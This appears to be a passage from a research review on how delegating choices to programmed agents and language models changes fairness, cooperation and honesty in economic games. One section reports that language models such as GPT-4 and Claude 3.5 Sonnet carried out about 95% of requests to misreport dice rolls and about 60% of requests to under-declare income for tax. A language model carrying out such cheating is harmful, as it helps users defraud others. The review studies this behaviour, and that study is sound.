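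If so, whoever chooses a car's default settings may affect how its owner treats other people. De Melo says in the press release that governments and manufacturers will probably share such decisions with the people who control the machines. A manufacturer that wants to please its customers might choose selfish settings, and owners might leave those unchanged too.

The Chinese participants mixed cooperation and defection more evenly than participants in similar studies abroad, many of whom always cooperated or always defected. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* attributes this to the Chinese ideal of moderation. But the paper compares separate studies, which may also have differed in their instructions, payments or participants.

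### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group has to contribute enough to a common account to avoid the risk of a large loss. Researchers use the game as a simple model of problems such as climate change. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues gave each player in a group of four 40 coins, worth £4. Players could contribute up to 4 coins in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 80 coins in total, everyone kept their remaining coins. Otherwise, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose them.

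If each player gives 20 coins, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player's average payoff is

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20.

Giving a fair share and giving nothing are therefore equally good on average, as long as everyone does the same. Contributing to a group that misses the target is worse. A player who gives 20 coins in such a group ends up with 10 on average.

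Because the averages are equal, contributing may reflect a dislike of risk rather than generosity.

Players in the dilemma can also punish each other. Suppose three players have each given 4 coins a round for five rounds, while the fourth has given nothing. The account holds 60 coins. If the three share the remaining cost, each pays about 6.7 more and keeps about 13.3, while the fourth keeps 40. If they refuse, they end up with an average of 10 each and the fourth with an average of 20. Refusing therefore costs each of them about 3.3 coins and the fourth player 20. Similarly, refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game hurts both players but hurts the proposer more.

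### More groups reach the target

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), by Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, used an earlier version of the game with groups of six, a target of 120 coins and a 90% risk of loss. A fair share was again 20 coins out of 40. But if nobody gave anything, the average payoff was 4 coins (0.1 × 40), so even selfish players had a strong reason to want the group to succeed.

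One set of participants chose among five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three gave a fixed 0, 2 or 4 coins every round. The other two responded to how much the rest of the group had given in the previous round. A "compensator" contributed only if that total was 10 coins or less, and a "reciprocal" agent only if it was 10 or more.

Another set of participants customised an agent. They chose its first contribution and a threshold for the rest of the group's contributions, then decided how much the agent should contribute if those contributions were above, at or below the threshold.

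With ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups (86.7%) reached the target, as did 7 of 8 (87.5%) with customised agents and 8 of 12 (66.7%) when people played directly. The experiment was small, and if we combine the two kinds of agent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if agents made no difference. The groups that played directly also came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, so differences between participants or sessions may have contributed to the gap.

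The agents people picked are more informative than the success rates. More people picked the agent that always gave 4 or the reciprocal agent than a model based on direct play predicted, and fewer picked the one that never gave anything. Among the 48 people who customised an agent, 31.3% made one that always gave 2 coins, and 41% made one that compensated when others gave too little. Only 10.4% made a reciprocal agent, and 8.3% made one that gave nothing.

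The compensating agents' generosity is debatable. They rescue a group that is falling short, but many stop contributing once others contribute enough. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe some of these agents as cooperative, but elsewhere call compensating strategies mostly selfish because players who use them are happy to let others contribute.

Despite the higher success rates, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. People who had customised an agent were more willing to use one again than people who had picked a ready-made one. Payoffs were more unequal when people used agents.

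### Near misses

Terrucha and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 460 people in 115 groups. Some participants could contribute 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, and others 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. With three levels, groups that used agents gave more than groups that played directly. With five levels, they gave about the same but reached the target much less often.

The table compares how often groups reached the target in the two studies. The figures for 2025 are from the first of two games. The paper doesn't break down the agent groups exactly, so those figures are approximate.

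| Study | Levels | Played directly | Used agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, ready-made agents | 3 | 67% of 12 groups | 87% of 15 groups |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, customised agents | 3 | The same 12 groups | 88% of 8 groups |
| Terrucha and colleagues | 3 | 77% of 22 groups | About three quarters of 27 groups |
| Terrucha and colleagues | 5 | 91% of 22 groups | About half of 44 groups |

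The results for five levels are the strongest evidence about success in either study, and they favour direct play. This difference would be very unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.001).

To program an agent in this experiment, people chose its first contribution and then filled out a table that set how much it would give for each possible average contribution by the others in the previous round. They could also make the agent switch to a second table when the common account reached a certain level. Once the game began, they couldn't change anything.

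A group of well-meaning agents can narrowly fail under these rules. Suppose, with five levels, that all four agents match the others' average contribution, rounded to the nearest coin. Three of them start by giving 2 coins, but the fourth starts with 1. The first round brings in 7 coins. From then on, every agent sees an average that rounds to 2, so each gives 2 and the group contributes 8 coins a round. The total is

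7 + 9 × 8 = 79,

and a single missing coin gives everyone a 50% chance of losing what they have left. If they were playing directly, somebody would presumably notice before the end and add a coin.

Terrucha and colleagues call these precision errors. The groups' average contribution can be close to the target while individual groups fall well above or below it. If totals follow a bell curve centred on 80, half of the groups fail. To succeed 90% of the time, groups have to aim higher:

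average needed = 80 + 1.28 × standard deviation.

With an invented standard deviation of 5 coins, the average has to be about 86. With a standard deviation of 15, the average has to be about 99, so each person gives almost 5 coins more than a fair share to protect against missing the target.

The direct players could adjust to each other's contributions during the game. Many gave a lot in the early rounds and less later. Agents rarely did this and were more likely to give a high amount throughout. Large contributions through agents are not entirely a sign of generosity, since some of the extra money came from agents that kept paying when the group no longer needed it.

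### A second game

After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues surprised the participants with a second one in the same groups. Everyone saw how much each member had earned. People with agents also saw how the others had programmed theirs, and could then reprogram their own.

With three levels, agent groups gave an average of 91.78 coins in the first game, almost 12 more than they needed. In the second game the average fell to 79.85. Because the totals were no less scattered, an average just below 80 left many groups short. The agent groups still gave more than groups playing directly, but the evidence was weaker than in the first game. The researchers tested only for a difference in the expected direction (p = 0.024), and a test that allowed for either direction would have been borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

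People who played through agents contributed more in the second game if their group had failed in the first, and less if it had succeeded. People who played directly tended to contribute less in the second game either way. Direct groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, which Terrucha and colleagues interpret as a sign of grudges. Earlier failure had no clear effect on the total contributed by groups using agents.

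The evidence for grudges is thin because only seven groups failed when playing directly, compared with 29 that used agents. The two kinds of group also had different information. People have less reason to be angry when they can see that another player's agent gave little because of a badly chosen rule than when they see only that the player gave little. Showing people the programs might therefore reduce grudges even if programming itself does not.

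The change in contributions also doesn't prove that people learned from their mistakes. The same four agents would have produced the same total again, so people must have changed their programs. But even if they had changed them at random, unusually low or high group totals would probably have moved toward the average. The drop in the average across all groups, from 91.78 to 79.85, is better evidence of learning, because random changes wouldn't normally bring it so close to the target.

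### Agents as commitments

Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the benefits of agents to commitment. Someone who plays directly may plan to contribute but then change her mind, either because she is tempted to keep her money or because another player's selfishness annoys her. An agent with fixed instructions keeps to the plan. In the earlier example with one free rider, three angry people might refuse to pay the missing 20 coins, but three agents programmed to make up a shortfall would pay.

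Fernández Domingos and colleagues also put three people together with three agents from groups that had succeeded before. Only 11 of these 16 mixed groups (69%) reached the target, about the same share as groups of people alone. This fits the idea that commitment is what helps, since agents would then help less when half the players can still change their minds. But with so few groups, the true success rate could have been considerably higher or lower.

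In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of people thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. People may therefore blame an agent when a group fails, even if it did its share.

An agent with fixed instructions can still react to other players. In the experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, only 16 of the 284 people with agents programmed a contribution that stayed the same whatever the others did. Anyone who wanted to punish selfish players could have told their agent to stop contributing when others gave little. Among people who customised an agent in 2022, few did this and many did the opposite. Since they could have planned to retaliate, being unable to retaliate on impulse can't fully explain their restraint.

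Terrucha and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who decide in advance are in a "cold" state, before anyone has given them a reason to be angry. On this view, agents help because their owners make calmer plans, and not only because the agents stick to those plans. If people could revise their instructions at any moment, they would no longer be committed to their plan, but they would still have made it calmly. The reprogramming experiment by de Melo and colleagues therefore fits the calm-planning explanation better, although players who can revise their programs during a game may also become angry.

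Neither study of the collective-risk dilemma included people who decided everything in advance without an agent, so we can't tell whether using an agent has any effect beyond making people decide early. De Melo and colleagues included such a group in one of their bargaining experiments and found little difference between it and the people who used agents.

Commitment can also reduce cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation: The Role of Costly Strategy Adjustments*, people programmed strategies for games with many rounds and could change them as they played. They cooperated less when changing a strategy cost money, possibly because cooperation in a long game depends on being able to respond to a partner. Starting by cooperating is risky if stopping is expensive when the other player takes advantage, and two players who start badly also have to pay to switch to cooperating.

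### Machines that act during the encounter

Experiments on driving assistance suggest that what a machine does also matters. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado and colleagues had 150 pairs of online participants drive small robotic cars by remote control. The pairs played a version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers block each other's path and each would rather the other gave way. Over repeated meetings, a pair can take turns giving way.

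Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. Automatic steering had the opposite effect, since drivers stopped returning each other's favours and looked after their own interests. This continued even after the researchers switched the steering assistance off, and letting the drivers communicate didn't solve the problem.

The car's automatic steering intervened during the encounter, and these drivers had written no rule for it in advance, so they had no calm moment to decide how considerate to be. Automatic steering may also have removed chances for people to learn to trust each other. If a car avoids a collision by itself, its driver has less reason to give way, and the other driver can't tell whether a swerve was a favour.

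In a later experiment, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (2025), Shirado and colleagues had 240 people play the game with either physical robotic cars or virtual ones. People returned favours more readily with the physical cars, but assistance from the car still made them more self-centred. The air-conditioning experiments used only imaginary cars, so drivers on a real road might be more considerate than the participants who chose directly. In that case, programming a car in advance would have less room to improve their behaviour.

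## Instructing AI systems by goals and in plain language

In most of the experiments on bargaining and self-driving cars, people specified in advance exactly what their agents would do. With a language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary text, someone can instead type "get me a fair deal" and leave the numbers to the program. A less specific instruction leaves its author with less to decide, which can change what people ask for.

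### From an exact offer to a broad goal

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has 20 tickets to divide. She could instruct an agent in any of these ways:

| Form | What she might specify | What the machine fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Offer 8 tickets | Nothing |
| Rule for each case | Offer 8 in the first game, then 10 if the responder refused last time and 8 if not | Nothing, if the rules cover every case |
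| Examples | Earlier games in which proposers offered 7, 8 and 9 | The pattern in the examples, and an offer that fits it |
| Broad goal | A dial set somewhere between "be fair" and "win the most tickets" | The offer that goes with that setting |
| Written request | "Keep a bit more than half, but don't insult them" | How many tickets "a bit more" is, and what would be insulting |

A person who gives an AI system an exact action or a rule has to think of a number. If she sets a dial instead, she doesn't have to, and she may not learn what she offered until after the game. A written request can be as exact as a rule, such as "offer 8 tickets", or vaguer than the dial, such as "do your best for me".

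People can leave out something they care about because it didn't occur to them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. People may also be vague on purpose, if they want something they would rather not say outright.

### Reporting dice through a machine

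In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how the form of an instruction affects honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. Another wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". A third group picked one of three sets of example reports for a machine to learn from. The reports were always accurate in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always six in the third. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

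The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and the table includes only those people and the group that had no machine.

| How people reported | Share who were honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | 90% to 98% | 93% to 99% |
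| By rules | About 75% | 67% to 81% | 67% to 84% |
| By examples | About 50% | 43% to 60% | 37% to 58% |
| By a goal | About 15% | 8% to 19% | 10% to 25% |

These differences are very large. If we combine the first two rows and compare them with the last two, the odds of honesty differ by a factor of 12.6 in the first study and 20.1 in the second, equivalent to a d of about 1.4 and 1.7. In the second study, people who wanted to cheat may have been more eager to use the machine, but random assignment rules this out in the first.

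But the dial probably exaggerates the drop in honesty. People counted as honest only if they turned it all the way to "maximize accuracy". Someone who set it at random would do this one time in seven, or 14% of the time, which is about the share of people who counted as honest. Someone who picked the examples at random would count as honest a third of the time, while hardly anyone could write six honest rules by accident. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. This analysis accounts for people who set the dial one notch short of "maximize accuracy", but not for people who set it carelessly.

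The dial and the examples also show people dishonest options. Someone who reports her own rolls has to think of lying herself, but someone using the dial sees "maximize profit" printed on it and may assume that the researchers wouldn't offer a setting they disapproved of.

The result for rules is harder to explain, and the researchers hadn't expected it. People who wrote rules cheated much more than people who reported for themselves (d of about 1.0), even though writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" means stating the lie explicitly. In the experiments on fairness and cooperation, deciding in advance mostly made people behave better. Perhaps it is easier to write a false rule once than to look at a 1 and type a 6 over and over. There was also no other player to be fair to, since the cheating took money only from the researchers.

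### Requests in plain language

In the third study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people did the task in three ways, in random order. They reported the rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a human agent, and wrote one for a chatbot. Afterwards they went through ten rolls and said what they had meant each agent to report.

People said that 25% of their instructions asked for dishonest reports. That is about the same rate as for rules, and about five times the rate among people who reported their own rolls in the first two studies. The comparison with those studies is loose because everyone in the third study first watched short videos that included examples of cheating.

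People didn't clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent (p = 0.12). The comparison is fairly good because the same people wrote both instructions in the same form.

A later study used taxes instead of dice. The 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and chatbots to declare 82.9%. The difference is statistically significant but tiny (d is about 0.06, estimated from the published intervals). Köbis and colleagues point out that even 2 percentage points can matter across a whole country's taxpayers.

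Plain language also had a practical drawback. The researchers had to drop another 257 people from the tax study for giving the agent instructions that made no sense, mostly by asking it to work out the tax or change the rate. A form with boxes to fill in would have prevented most of these mistakes.

### What the machines did with the requests

These percentages describe what people asked for, which can differ from what the machine did. In the first two studies, the machines were simple programs. The one behind the dial chose a target total between 35 and 60, then changed rolls at random until they added up to it. Someone who turned the dial halfway therefore asked for extra money without deciding which roll to lie about. The program that learned from the "always six" examples inflated its reports a great deal, but a little less than the examples did, because it didn't always report a six.

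When the instructions were written, it mattered much more whether a person or a language model received them. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as human agents and paid them for reporting what the person who wrote the instruction wanted. Even so, across the dice and tax studies, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Language models carried out about 95% with dice and about 60% with taxes.

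About 15% of the instructions in the dice study asked for a six every time. At that rate, if 100 people wrote instructions, language models would cheat fully for about 14 of them and human agents for at most about 6, although the requests were the same. The difference remained when the researchers gave the models instructions meant for people and the people instructions meant for models.

The models in these tests, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. Even those models usually refused when the researchers ended the instruction with a sentence that forbade any misreporting of the rolls. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked well only on GPT-4, the oldest of them.

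### Whether a broad goal is an abstract one

Construal level theory seems highly relevant to these results. "Maximize profit" is a purpose, like "securing the house" on the form used to measure abstraction, and "if the roll is 3, report 6" is a step, like "putting a key in the lock".

Participants were least honest when they set a goal with the dial and most honest with the rules. We would expect the opposite if setting a goal makes people think abstractly and abstract thinking brings moral principles to mind.

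Psychological distance can't explain the pattern either. Whether people wrote rules, picked examples or set the dial, they did it before the machine made its reports, for the same money and at the expense of the same researchers. They were equally far from the moment of action and from anyone affected, yet honesty ranged from about 75% to about 15%.

A defender of the theory has two good replies. First, a person can write an abstract instruction without thinking abstractly, and in the dice studies Köbis and colleagues asked people how guilty, responsible or in control they felt, but not how they had pictured the task. Second, the dial sets the purpose of making money against the purpose of telling the truth, and abstract thinking might strengthen either. This second reply keeps the theory from being wrong about the dial, but only because the theory then makes no prediction about it. Defenders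 gave up a prediction in the same way when they argued that "why" questions can direct attention to excuses.

### Leaving the lie unsaid

Köbis and colleagues have a different explanation, which they used to predict the main result before collecting the data. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without stating it, so they can tell themselves they only asked for a good result.

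In a simple version of this idea, a person cheats if

g > e × m,

where g is what she gains by cheating, m is how much it would bother her to tell an open lie, and e is how openly the instruction makes her state it, from 0 to 1. Suppose the gain is 25 cents and an open lie would bother her as much as losing 40 cents. If she has to write rules, e is 1 and she stays honest. If e is only 0.4 with the dial, cheating costs her the equivalent of 16 cents and she turns it towards profit. Her principles haven't changed, and she needn't be thinking any more or less abstractly.

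This explains why people were less honest with examples than with rules, and least honest with goals, but not why they were less honest with rules than when reporting for themselves, since cheating requires an open lie in both cases.

The written instructions are a problem for it too. They gave people plenty of room to hint, but only 25% admitted to asking for dishonesty. Independent readers thought 40% of the same texts asked for dishonest reports. Readers and writers agreed that about 15% asked for full cheating, so they disagreed only about partial cheating, which readers saw in 25% of the texts and writers admitted in 10%. We would expect this gap if some people dropped hints they could later deny, although the readers may also have mistaken clumsy wording for hints. GPT-4 classified 26% of the texts as asking for dishonesty, close to the writers' own total.

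An experiment that changed only the words on the dial would help. Köbis and colleagues tried the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held, but those labels don't refer to lying either. If people became much more honest when the far end was labeled "report false numbers", that would be strong evidence that they had been avoiding an open lie.

People may also use a machine to avoid responsibility when their instruction is specific. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had people divide $10 with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that these people were shifting some of the responsibility onto the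 AI. Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so those who involved it weren't simply the selfish ones, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Dividing money and cooperating

Inês Terrucha, who led the larger of the collective-risk experiments, and Nils Köbis have since compared rules, goals, examples and written prompts in games where another player is affected. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a report on a conference talk by Terrucha, describes a plan to test 3,200 people in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather the other shovelled.

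In the first results, people were more generous in the dictator game when they acted through an AI agent than when they acted directly, but they were less cooperative in the other three games. The dictator game is the only one of the four in which the other player makes no decision. Doubts about whether other people's agents would cooperate could explain the result in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

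These results conflict with earlier ones, which point in opposite directions. People gave less when they involved ChatGPT in Tontrup and Sprigman's dictator game, but they cooperated more when they programmed self-driving cars in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Terrucha and Köbis haven't published figures for each form of instruction, so we can't tell whether rules raised cooperation, as they did with the cars, while goals or prompts lowered it.

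People probably apply the same standard of fairness to machines and people. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated an even split of money as the most appropriate division, whether a person or a language model made it. If people give less generous instructions to a language model, it is unlikely to be because they consider greed more acceptable from a machine.

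### Prompts for bargaining agents

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts, or written instructions, for language-model agents that haggled over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal at any price in between made both better off, by $4,000 in total. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

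Each person wrote one prompt for a buying agent and one for a selling agent. They could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting the prompts. Their bonus was their average gain in the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the $4,000 evenly would earn $2. People also negotiated directly with each other, with the same car and prices.

Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an employment contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. The agent has to fill the gaps, and it does whatever its training has made likely.

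The agents' results varied widely, with one cluster at an even split and another at zero. To find out why, the researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. These numbers accounted for 63% of the variation in results. Measured traits of the people who wrote the prompts, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Neither would have predicted the results if the variation had come only from randomness in the language model.

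People bargaining directly most often split the gain evenly, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports in its abstract that results were, if anything, more spread out when people used AI agents. It also reports that some links between people's traits and their results reversed with agents, and Bronevetsky gives the gap between men and women as an example.

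The results don't show that people become less fair when they write prompts, because the researchers paid everyone to get as much as possible so that differences in taste wouldn't affect them. People differed mostly in how well they got a machine to do what they wanted, which Imas and colleagues call machine fluency. According to Bronevetsky, the weaker prompts set strict limits, such as a highest price, while the better ones described a strategy and an overall aim. In this setting, where nobody had anything to hide, leaving more to the machine could be a sign of skill.

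Other projects have used prompts for bargaining without comparing them with people's direct choices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the language model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the instructions for agents that traded real goods on their behalf. An interview can bring up wishes people wouldn't have thought to write down, but it also lets the model influence the instructions it carries out.

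### The same person's prompt and choices

The best way to find out whether people instruct a machine to do what they would do themselves is to compare each person's prompt with that person's own choices. Ellis and Huang did this for gambles, with 267 Americans. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote a prompt describing their preferences while looking back at those choices. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with an agent's choices.

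The researchers gave one agent the prompt and another the first 13 choices, and had each predict the new choices. An agent given no information about the person provided a baseline.

| What the agent knew | Share of new choices it matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 8.5 |
| The person's prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| The person's earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |

So the average prompt helped the agent get less than one more choice right. The agent learned as much from two earlier choices between lotteries that were hard to compare as it did from the whole prompt.

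The 71% match leaves 29% of choices wrong, probably mostly because people aren't consistent enough for anyone to predict them perfectly. Even the agent that had seen 13 real choices got 26% wrong, and a standard economic model of risk-taking got 25% wrong. We can attribute only about 3 percentage points to the prompts, so the 71% is weak evidence that people often ask for something other than what they would choose.

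Even that small difference seems to come from difficulty writing rather than a change of mind. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person based on the same 13 choices, and an agent using those prompts matched 73% of the new choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", the average payoff.

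Participants were also poor judges of their own prompts. They had to choose which agent would act for them, and when one agent was better, only 56% picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

The study measured whether prompts matched choices, but not whether the prompts leaned towards caution or risk. The lotteries also affected nobody else's money, so people had no reason to present themselves as kinder than they were or to hide a selfish wish behind vague wording. A more revealing version would use the dictator game, with each person dividing money directly and also writing a prompt for an agent that divides it for them. The researchers would record separately how much the prompt asked the agent to give and how much the agent gave.

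### Different machines, different gaps

The difference between the request and the result also depends on the model. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten language models divide money. Four were consistently more generous than people, two consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the amount at stake. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

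*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that the models differed in how cooperative they were. Someone who tells a model to "divide the tickets sensibly" may therefore give away more or less depending on which company's model she uses. A researcher who looked only at how the tickets were divided could mistake the model's tendencies for the user's preferences.

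Models also differ in how closely they follow a person's instructions when these conflict with the person's past choices. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both a person's prompt and that person's earlier choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. If a woman tells her agent to be generous but has always kept most of the money herself, how generous the agent is may depend on which model she uses.

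## Which explanations fit the gap between instructions and direct choices

A model's tendencies can explain why an agent does something its owner didn't ask for, but not why people ask for something other than what they would do themselves.

Four results are especially useful for testing explanations of that difference because they compare people who chose directly with people who gave instructions. People who gave instructions offered slightly more tickets through an agent, refused low offers more often, cooperated more when programming a self-driving car, and lied more about die rolls when writing rules for a machine. The table compares these results with what we would expect under each explanation.

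| | Offers | Refusals of low offers | Cooperation with cars | Honesty about dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Higher | More | More | Less |
| Instructing is like choosing for someone else | Higher | Fewer | More | More |
| Instructing makes people think abstractly | Higher | More | More | More |
| Stating a rule for every case brings out norms | No change | More | Unclear | More |
| Instructing cools emotions | Higher if temptation cools | Fewer if anger cools, more if temptation cools | More if temptation cools | Less if discomfort at lying cools |
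| People think harder, and this makes them fairer | Higher | More | More | More |
| People think harder, and this makes them more selfish | Lower | Fewer | Less | Less |
| People protect a reputation | Higher | More | More | More |

Cooler emotion is the only explanation that can fit all four results, but only because we can choose the emotion after seeing them. The dice result should count for less when we judge explanations based on fairness, because there was no other player to treat fairly. Of the other three results, the one for refusals is the firmest and the one for offers is the weakest. Abstract thinking, harder thinking that makes people fairer, and reputation each fit every result except the dice, so we need other evidence to choose between them.

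### Choosing as if for someone else

In the bargaining and driving experiments, the person who gave the instructions kept whatever the agent won, so she was never a surrogate. Her choice also affected a counterpart, as it would have if she had played directly, so the counterpart's stake can't by itself explain why instructions differed from direct choices. We therefore can't simply apply the results on risk-taking for others to people who program machines.

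The idea that people treat their future selves somewhat as they treat others might still apply. Someone filling out an agent's form might see their later self, who will receive the offer, as a slightly different person, and find it easier to give away that person's tickets.

The refusals are evidence against the idea that instructing an agent is like choosing for a stranger. Kim, Schnall and colleagues found that responders refuse fewer unfair offers on a stranger's behalf, but refusals rose when participants instructed agents. Participants also programmed their agents just before playing, and a couple of minutes is too short for most people to see their future self as a stranger.

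Weaker feeling better explains the negotiation over phones, in which people who had trained an agent conceded much less than people who negotiated directly. This explanation requires only that the fear of ending up with nothing be weaker before a negotiation than during it. Cautious people similarly take more risk with a stranger's money, but here the fear can be weaker even when people are deciding for themselves.

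One explanation for how people choose for others is that they follow social norms. De Melo and colleagues think that people who program an agent also rely on such norms, because they need a rule that makes sense across many situations. That would explain larger offers and more refusals, but not why people wrote rules that misreported dice rolls.

### Whether programming makes people think abstractly

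In research on bargaining agents, construal level theory is mainly a suggested explanation. In the discussion section of their 2018 paper, de Melo and colleagues write that programming an agent may have led people to think about the situation more abstractly and therefore act more fairly. They didn't measure abstraction in any of their four experiments.

They support the suggestion with research on other subjects. Besides the experiments by Agerström and Björklund on moral choices in the distant future, they cite a study by Kortenkamp and Moore in which people who habitually considered future consequences cooperated more in a social dilemma. That habit is a personality trait, and people who have it may cooperate for many reasons other than abstract thinking. They also cite experiments by Henderson and colleagues and by De Dreu and colleagues in which negotiators who thought abstractly reached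 more mutually beneficial deals. In the phone negotiation, people with agents reached fewer deals, but this isn't a fair test of the idea because the scripted buyer conceded almost nothing, which left little room for a deal that benefits both sides.

The theory also applies only when there is some psychological distance. The classic experiments compare tomorrow with next year, whereas people programmed their bargaining agents minutes before the game. Likelihood had no clear effect on abstraction in the 78 laboratories, which weakens the possible reply that an offer of 3 tickets is distant because it may never arrive.

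### How much abstraction could explain

Even without a measurement, we can work out how much of the difference in refusals abstraction could plausibly explain. The difference in the second bargaining experiment, where people accepted 39% of low offers through an agent and 62% directly, has an F(1,195) of 18.89. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For two groups of equal size, we can convert F into d:

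d = 2 × √(18.89 / 195) ≈ 0.62.

In a linear model, the effect through abstraction is again a × b, where a is now how much programming raises abstraction. We have no figure for a, so the nearest substitute is the effect of imagining next year instead of tomorrow, which Calderon and colleagues put at 0.08. If we estimate b, the effect of abstraction on refusals, from how the two go together among people in the same group, and measure both in standard deviations, b is a correlation and can't exceed 1. So the most that abstraction could contribute is

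0.08 × 1 = 0.08,

or about 13% of 0.62. And a b of 1 is absurdly generous, since it would mean that knowing how abstractly someone thinks tells us exactly how often she refuses. With a b of 0.3, the contribution would be 0.024, about 4% of the total.

Both starting figures are uncertain, but not by enough to close the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance runs from about 0.34 to 0.91, and the interval for time's effect on abstraction has an upper limit of 0.16. Even with the highest figure for abstraction and the lowest for acceptance, abstraction explains less than half of the difference. Calderon and colleagues also calculated where the true effect of time in another laboratory would probably lie, and that range goes up to 0.29. Assuming that programming makes the game distant in all four ways at once doesn't help much, because the effects of time, space, likelihood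 and social distance (after the adjustment for positivity) add up to about 0.16.

The effect for larger offers had a d of about 0.29, with an interval that almost reaches zero. If the true effect is tiny, abstraction might account for all of it, but it would be explaining very little.

If b is 0.5, programming would have to raise abstraction by 1.24 (a) to explain the refusals. Explicitly telling people to imagine events in abstract rather than concrete terms changed their scores on the Behavior Identification Form by 1.42. Ticking "accept" or "reject" beside 21 offers would therefore have to change people's thinking almost as much as that instruction did. This seems unlikely, especially as going through offers one at a time looks like a rather concrete task.

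The calculation has several weak points, most importantly that programming an agent isn't the same as imagining a delay. Programming an agent might affect abstraction much more, but nobody has checked whether it does.

The form may also be a poor measure. Random noise in people's scores makes a real effect look smaller, but only a lot of noise would matter here. Even if only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real differences in abstraction, the true effect of time would be 0.08 / √0.25 = 0.16. A worse problem is that programming could change kinds of abstraction the form doesn't cover, such as a focus on causes rather than effects, which Calderon and colleagues mention.

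A linear model also assumes that each small increase in abstraction has the same effect. If a quarter of the participants were on the verge of refusing, a slight increase in abstraction could have made them all refuse. But almost any other slight influence would then have done the same, so we would have no particular reason to credit abstraction.

Defenders of the theory report an effect of time in their reanalysis and new experiment. Even with a b of 1, that effect could explain the refusals on its own only if it were almost eight times as large as the one in the 78 laboratories.

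### Deciding before the offer arrives

De Melo and colleagues prefer an explanation that doesn't depend on construal level theory. Someone responding to one offer can do whatever feels right, but someone who has to respond to every possible offer needs consistent answers, which a norm such as "about half is fair" provides. Because the strategy method had about the same effect as an agent, the cause is probably something the two share. In both, people stated a rule for every case and decided before seeing the offer, so either feature could explain the effect.

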